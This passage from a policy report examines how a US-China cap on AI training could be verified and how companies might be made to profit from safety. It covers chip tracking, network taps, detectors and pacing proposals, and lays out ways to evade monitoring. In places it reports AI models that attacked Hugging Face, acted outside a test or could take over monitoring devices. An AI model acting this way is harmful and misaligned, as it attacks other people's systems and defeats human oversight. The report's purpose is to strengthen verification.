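| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |

Larger clusters are easier to detect because they need more chips, electricity, cooling and staff. A cheater could use fewer chips by running them for longer. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 290,000 chips for 10 days but only about 7,900 for a year. The slower run would be easier to hide at any one moment, but the other side would have longer to find it. A year is also about twice the current gap between American and Chinese models, so the finished model might be out of date.

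### Counting chips and finding data centres

The two governments would first declare how many AI chips they had and where. Each would then look for chips missing from the other's list.

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

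Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for about 34 forbidden runs at once, though a million is only a rough upper limit on how many a cheater could have collected.

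In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Chips could also help reveal their own location, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses as a way to enforce export controls. For example, the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location limits how far away the chip can be.

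Each government can use satellites to find many of the other's large data centres without permission. A building for 10,000 chips may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that would be unusual on a building of that size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

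Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, so investigators could examine each one. But a cluster of 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Foreign investigators would also need local power companies to cooperate.

Our forbidden run would draw 29 megawatts, so it should be visible if nobody tries to hide it. If someone does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also caution that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

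### Recording and re-running the work

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. One option is to use security features inside the chips to keep a protected record of their work. This could give the most complete information, but only if both countries trusted the chips' manufacturers.

Another option is a network tap, a device that records data as it passes between computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on every link between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap stores only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. If the company later hands over the original data, inspectors can recalculate the codes and detect any change. The taps would miss a hidden cable or radio, so inspectors would have to search for those separately.

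Sensors outside a chip can also reveal what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into an AI chip while it was idle, training a model or running a finished one (inference). A detector that learned only the patterns of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising the training. In another test, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

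The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate detectors on 29,000 chips would raise about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine readings or ignore isolated alarms. A cheater could defeat the detector by secretly training a model while inspectors were recording what permitted work looked like.

Kimpson's detector checks compliance with a ban on all training, whereas our cap allows smaller runs. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that a cap is arguably harder to enforce, because inspectors have to establish how large each run is. The advantage of a cap is that some training can continue.

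Inspectors could check a company's declared training work by re-running samples of it. The company would save copies of its model during training, and inspectors would repeat a randomly chosen stretch from one copy to see whether it produced the next. If 1% of the declared pieces of work were false, re-running 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece.

When inspectors repeat a company's AI computation to check it, small differences from the original result can make cheating hard to prove, since the company could blame them on the way AI chips round numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that modern inference software can reproduce a result exactly if inspectors know the relevant settings. In that case, the company can't blame rounding for differences in inference, but the paper doesn't establish that a huge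 training run could be repeated as exactly.

Re-running declared work also would not detect work that a company left out. Inspectors would therefore compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. If 100 chips ran all day, the company would have to account for 2,400 chip-hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) judge that company logs with basic audits would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all computing power, a company with 500,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000, enough for our forbidden run.

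### Protecting secrets during inspections

More access makes cheating easier to detect but theft easier to commit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to check the work without showing it to the other country:

1. Chips or network devices produce codes that commit the company to a particular set of records without revealing them.
2. The company sends the encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard.
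3. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes.
4. The computers run the other government's secret tests on the records and release only the results.

For our cap, the result could be a statement that no training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. American officials wouldn't see a Chinese company's model or training methods, and the company wouldn't see the tests.

Both governments would still have to trust the monitoring equipment. Once a factory has made an advanced chip, nobody can check its entire structure without destroying it, so either side might suspect a hidden backdoor. Harack and colleagues suggest using simpler chips for the monitoring devices, which the two countries could make together. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors do not need to enter sensitive sites.

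Delaying inspections would protect a company's newest work, but a 100-day delay would let the forbidden run in our example finish before anyone checked it. The governments would have to decide how much certainty to give up for secrecy.

### Employees and spies

People who work on a secret project could reveal it even if every technical check failed. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes that reward and protect employees who report violations through confidential channels. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

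These methods work best against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report is over 99%, but with 20 it is 18%. The real chance could be much lower if staff feared prison or thought cheating was patriotic. If AI systems did more of the research, fewer people might need to know about a violation.

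Intelligence agencies can search for cheating without the other country's consent, using spies, intercepted messages and hacking. They may find sites missing from an official declaration. But a government may be unwilling to publish evidence that would expose a source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without that evidence. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector revealed much of it to Western governments.

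### How ready the methods are

The table combines assessments by Baker, Harack, Scher and their colleagues with the pilots under way in 2026.

| Method | Development so far | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | Governments already use both | Immediately for satellites; under a year for human intelligence |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Little preparation |
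| Tracking new chips | Few suppliers to monitor, but no international system | Depends on suppliers and governments |
| Network taps and sensors | Experiments and pilots | Several months at best for the devices |
| Re-running samples | Small pilots | A few years as part of a complete system |
| New security features in chips | Unsolved technical problems | Several years |

Some leading chips already have features for keeping computations confidential, so a partial system could start before new chips arrive. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that uses network taps and re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds these tools and has an interest in their success, so adversarial tests are especially useful. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its monitoring and publish the results, including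 failures.

The United States and China could test monitoring devices together, as the Americans and Soviets did in the Joint Verification Experiment. Such tests need not make anyone's AI more powerful.

### Cheaper training and smaller runs

A fixed cap on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same amount. If the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁶ in two years and 10²⁵ in four. A cap of 10²⁶ would allow the model by the fourth year. Governments could lower the cap to 10²⁵, but a 100-day run that broke it could use as little as about 3 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

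Developers can also spread a training run over many places. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes methods that could in theory train a large model over connections of less than 100 megabits a second. Modern data centres use connections at least 4,000 times faster. A cheater could then divide 29,000 chips among 29 ordinary-looking buildings. Counting chips would still help even if searching for large data centres did not, because the total number of chips would stay the same.

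A company could also split one run into several and claim each was below the cap. It might train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, then continue training it and call this a new run. To close this loophole, the cap would have to cover all the training behind a model. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations and monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. This would make evasion harder, but inspectors would have to monitor many more places.

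Small experiments cause a different problem because companies use them to discover better training methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a cap on large runs alone would let these discoveries accumulate. AI could then improve suddenly once large runs resumed, or China could steal the discoveries in the meantime. Lifland proposes that auditors instead check how much of a company's computing power goes to AI research, safety work and serving customers. A limit based on a model's abilities, such as how well it predicts text, would also account for better methods, but inspectors would need to test the model itself.

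### Promises from easier to harder to check

A cap on training is neither the easiest promise to check nor the hardest.

| Promise | Possible check | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | See whether the company publishes them, then repeat some tests | A stronger model kept secret |
| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with attacks the other country has detected | An accident that stayed inside a company |
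| Limit large training runs | Count chips and audit their work | Hidden chips or many small runs |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Inspect procedures and equipment | A later software change |
| Build no secret self-improving AI | Monitor nearly all AI research | Research disguised as ordinary work |

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a test result, but not whether it tested its best model honestly. California's frontier AI law is a step towards solving this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how companies could disclose evidence for government bodies to verify. Amodo suggests a technical check to confirm that the model running on a group of chips is the one that passed the tests.

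Each government could check some of the other's incident reports, because the victim of an attack may already know about it. But if a model escapes its restrictions and a company stops it before it reaches another network, the other government may never find out.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is much harder to verify. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and soldiers could turn off the approval requirement after an inspection.

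A ban on secret self-improving AI would be even harder to check, because AI that improves other AI can spend most of its time reading and writing code, just as it would for an ordinary customer. Lifland points out that even a rule delaying a company's internal use of a new model would be difficult to enforce. Auditors would have to separate internal from external work and make sure a model officially serving customers wasn't secretly helping with the company's research.

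### Estimates of feasibility

Supporters think verification could cover much of this within a few years. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. They expect rules on AI weapons to remain only partly verifiable.

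Baker and colleagues also found plausible ways to address every technical problem they identified. But they expect that cheaters could get around monitoring devices and chip features until researchers make substantial progress. Miles Brundage contributed to both assessments, so they are not fully independent. Both also depend on governments paying for the work and letting inspectors in.

More sceptical assessments focus on what inspectors would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first method to fail as caps get lower, because the other methods only work on chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build monitoring systems that withstand highly capable AI. An AI that is very good at finding security flaws might help a cheater falsify records or take over the monitoring devices.

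Some people want governments to start preparing before they agree on any limits. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Without such tools, a strict agreement would be much more disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Checking that a data centre has no power is easier than checking what its chips are computing, but a shutdown would also stop the AI services that people and businesses use.

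## Ways to make safety pay in a competition

Inspections can expose a broken promise, but companies and governments are more likely to keep a promise if doing so also benefits them. Proposals for creating such benefits range from winning foreign buyers with trustworthy models to agreeing on a common pace of development. Most of the evidence so far comes from American companies, so it is a weak guide to how Chinese companies would respond.

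### Competing for foreign users

If foreign buyers preferred models that were reliable and hard to misuse, American and Chinese companies would have to be more careful to win their business. The buyers would benefit too, and the two governments would not have to trust each other for this to work.

Both countries already compete for these buyers. In July 2025 Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete packages of American AI chips, models and applications. The same month, the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), urged Washington to make the United States the "AI partner of choice" for countries that had not sided with either power. *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* also recommends promoting American technology abroad and strengthening export controls.

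China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Roytburg reports that Beijing pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Roytburg counts 29 partner nations and Asia Times (2026) counts 28, possibly because Asia Times leaves out China. China can also offer these countries cheap, open models that they can run and alter without an American company's permission.

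Both campaigns mainly promise access to AI, and there is little sign that buyers choose models for their safety. The popularity of DeepSeek and Z.ai on OpenRouter suggests that price matters a lot to developers, although they may also consider these models safe enough. During the attack on Hugging Face, the company switched to a Chinese model because safeguards led closed American models to refuse to help.

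Buyers have reason to pay for safeguards that protect them. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel that every production stoppage a factory avoids cuts its losses. A factory owner will therefore pay more for AI that works reliably. But the owner gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from designing a virus. Competition for customers can therefore make AI more reliable without making a catastrophe much less likely.

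Governments could reward safety more than other customers do, because they have to consider harm to everyone in their country. Members of the Chinese-led organisation could ask for test results before they adopt a model. One founding member, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council that keeping human judgement and control was the top priority. It also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A country with both concerns would probably respond better to an offer of computing power and help with testing than to a list of requirements.

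Competition over standards can also make such countries suspicious. If buyers everywhere adopted American tests, American companies would have an advantage because they would already know how to pass them. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, accused Washington of promoting global rules that would put other nations at a permanent disadvantage.

### Liability, insurance and access to markets

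Liability makes companies pay for harm to people who are not their customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $10 million of damage a year on average. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it $1 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, but if courts would make it pay for all of the damage, the safeguard saves it $10 million a year, twice the cost.

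Liability fails to reward safety when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $500 million can't pay $2 billion, so the safeguard saves it at most $2.5 million a year, too little to justify buying it. Compulsory insurance could fix this, because an insurer that had to cover the full $2 billion could charge a company with the safeguard about $10 million less a year.

But the insurer would have to know that the safeguard works, and frontier AI doesn't have a long enough accident record for calculating premiums. Thousands of customers might also use the same faulty model and make claims at once. Insurance could encourage precautions against data leaks or ordinary cyberattacks, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

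In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) prefers liability to rules that the AI industry helps to design. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could hold companies responsible for harm much more aggressively. American courts would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer that gives its model away. They could more easily collect from American businesses that use the model, and those businesses would then have a reason to ask how the developer had tested it.

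Large customers can demand tests without waiting for an accident. American AI companies are helping the US government adopt their systems, and they could lose some of that business if agencies were allowed to buy only independently tested models. The Chinese government could impose a similar rule on its state-owned companies. But a government may want fewer safeguards when it buys AI for its own army or spies.

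If a market admitted only tested models, the rule would apply to both American and Chinese sellers, so careful companies would not lose customers there to careless ones. In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In an essay that month, he argued that earlier, lighter measures were not enough now that models had become tools of national strategic importance.

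Some evidence suggests that access to a market motivates companies, since several published fuller safety policies as American and European legal deadlines approached. Governments can also close a market abruptly. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Losing twenty days of sales is a serious penalty, but companies can only prepare if they know which tests their models have to pass.

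### Promises that depend on the other side

A conditional commitment takes effect only if a rival makes the same one. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country that is careful alone gets 0 while its rival gets 5. With a conditional commitment, neither country has to be careful until both have signed, so each gets 4 if both sign and 1 otherwise. Neither loses anything by signing, provided the other keeps its word.

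Much then depends on how quickly they can detect cheating. Suppose these payoffs are monthly and the agreement lasts 24 months. A country that complies throughout earns 4 a month, or 96 in total. One that cheats from the start earns 5 a month until its rival notices and 1 a month afterwards, so if it cheats secretly for six months, it earns 48. It would need more than 18 months of secret cheating to come out ahead. If secret cheating earned 10 a month, it would break even after eight months. If cheating could produce a decisive advantage, the threat to resume racing would not deter it, because the cheater would already have won.

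OpenAI has taken a small step that its competitors could match. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that show how well OpenAI's models predict text. He acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

OpenAI published its scores without waiting for anyone else, which risked letting competitors learn from them and reveal nothing themselves. Under a conditional commitment, it would have published only if they did too. American companies would reach such an agreement more easily with each other than with a Chinese company, because they work under the same government and compete for many of the same researchers.

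Governments could start with similarly small exchanges, such as matching reports on AI incidents. Larger bargains are harder because each side wants something different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", but Xi wants looser ones. Chen expected the September talks to produce only "toothless" clauses on managing risk, because Washington would not compromise on the controls. Beijing has little reason to act on a conditional promise that leaves out what it most wants.

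### Sharing safety methods and spending a lead

A developer can benefit from giving a safety method to a rival if the rival's accident would harm them both. If a competitor lost control of a model, the developer might face the same attack as everyone else, followed by a public backlash against the whole industry. The developer doesn't need anything in return, as the United States did not need a Soviet promise before sharing its designs for nuclear locks. But the rival may not use the method, and under some conditions better safety makes competitors more willing to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

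Amodei describes another way one company's precautions can spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Researchers often join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence.

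This mechanism is plausible because talented researchers are scarce, and eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. But Amodei is judging his own company's strategy, and the other companies may have had their own reasons for adopting frameworks. The pressure is probably weaker in China, since most researchers who turn down a job at DeepSeek are not weighing it against one at Anthropic. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

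A country that is ahead could also use its lead to slow down. *America First* considers whether the United States could do this on its own, given the paper's view that no other country can produce a frontier model. The answer depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. If China is six months behind and keeps its pace while American companies slow to half speed, China catches up in twelve months. In that time American companies make six months of normal progress, so the slowdown gains six months for safety work. A sharper or milder slowdown would change how soon China caught up, but not the six months gained.

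Slowing down gains America more time if part of China's progress comes from American models and discoveries, because that part slows down too. If a share *d* of China's progress falls in proportion to America's, the time gained is the lead divided by (1 − *d*).

| Share of China's progress that depends on American work | Time gained from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Half | 12 months |
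| Three-quarters | 24 months |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. By this calculation, the United States could gain that much time by slowing down alone only if at least half of China's progress depended on the United States. Even then, it would have no lead left at the end. If it ended the slowdown earlier, it would keep part of its lead but gain less time.

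Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. He is probably right about commercial advantage if all American competitors slow down together. The national lead would still shrink unless China slowed too, which helps explain why he wants to keep the export controls. Anthropic has also warned the United States and its allies against "squandering" their advantage over China. The two positions are compatible only if the controls, or an agreement with Beijing, slow Chinese developers about as much as pacing slows American ones.

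### Agreed pacing

Amodei wrote his September 2026 essay because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable models could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training altogether.

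His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had spoken against slowing down.

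Even if executives agreed on "paced" development, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that their companies would still need to define it, find a way to check compliance and win government support. Winning that support is partly a legal problem, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such agreements usually hurt customers. Some observers think Trump could use competition law against a joint slowdown. A new law could remove this obstacle and bind companies that refused to join.

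In November Amodei outlined such a law. It would require companies to assess risks, allow tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much would be tempted to apply for those jobs, and evaluators paid as well as the staff would probably depend on the same investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. A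 public body could address much of this by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all frontier companies.

Amodei and Altman made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global system for incident alerts. Altman also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The ban would be easy to accept because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making such weapons by any method. The ban would add more if it also required developers to test whether their models could help someone make them.

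A coalition of democracies would leave out many of the countries that AI could harm. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. An international body could then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This body would have more legitimacy than an American-led group, but it would need the consent of the US government, which rejects global control of AI.

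On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

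OpenAI says shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind, and that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes the current text, since a company could move each limit on reaching it. A limit that changes over time could still restrain companies if an independent regulator decided when to raise it.

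### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct *N* tokens of a passage a combined probability of *P*, its perplexity is *P* to the power of −1/*N*.

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The combined probability is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

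Pachocki argues that most AI techniques rely on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data. Better prediction should therefore indicate a more capable model. A perplexity limit would also cover gains from better training methods, which a cap on computing power does not.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but identifies two problems. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and they train their models on different data. If another model divided the same passage into four tokens and gave it the same combined probability of 1/16, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, though it predicted the passage no better. Scoring the text by its number of characters would fix the first problem but not the second.

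The larger problem is that perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, so a limit that allowed GPT-4 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2 too, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much more capable. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from training after pretraining, including training to reason through problems. Perplexity has improved a lot in OpenAI's newer models, so a limit might work better now, but only while pretraining remains important.

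A company could exploit this gap by keeping its perplexity score within the limit while putting more effort into later training, so that its models still became better at hacking or AI research.

The same post by thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. It could be one of several warning signs, alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities. A company whose model reached any of them would have to stop and show its safeguards.

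Perplexity would be unusually easy to check for some Chinese models. When a developer publishes a model's weights as they were after pretraining, anyone can calculate its perplexity without the developer's help. Closed American models and secret models in either country would need an inspector.

### Who would gain from a limit

Limiting how capable AI becomes would let China catch up with the United States, while limiting how fast it improves would let the United States keep its lead. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure, the best Chinese model scores 94, and both normally improve by one point a month. If neither may exceed 106, the American model has to stop improving after six months and the Chinese one catches up after twelve. If both may improve at only half their normal speed, they reach 106 and 100 after a year, so the United States is still six points ahead.

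China therefore has more reason to accept a ceiling, and the United States has more reason to accept a speed limit. Altman and Brockman propose a series of ceilings, while Amodei's plan includes limits on speed. A compromise could slow the leader more than the laggard without letting the gap close completely, but it would require a measure of the gap that both countries trusted.

A ceiling would help competitors catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which complicates the charge that pacing would simply protect the leading companies. But the cost of proving that a model is safe makes it harder for smaller companies to catch up. A $20 million testing programme would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei wants lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect many start-ups,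 but not a small company trying to reach the frontier.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincerely worried, but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. When the September essay appeared, the company was preparing to go public and had recently become profitable. Warnings about AI's power can also advertise it. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. OpenAI's September pause and its publication of sensitive scores are some evidence of sincerity, but neither required it to give up its position as a leading developer.

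No Chinese company has joined the six American ones that signed the White House accord, and Beijing first responded to Amodei's essay by calling it "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. They think Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already acted outside the bounds of a test. Until Beijing reconsiders, an American agreement can reduce the pressure American companies put on each other, but would leave them exposed to Chinese competitors.

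Clement Delangue of Hugging Face objects to the concentration of power that such agreements could encourage. He told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He also argued from his company's experience that open models help defenders. Developers of closed models could also help trusted defenders by giving them versions with fewer restrictions, but those defenders would still need the developers' permission.

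Pacing can still allow open releases. A government could let developers publish models that are well below the frontier and have passed tests for dangerous abilities, and hold back more powerful ones. Most people would still have access to useful AI, and many Chinese companies could keep their business model. But the tests would have to cover what a model could do after someone retrained it.
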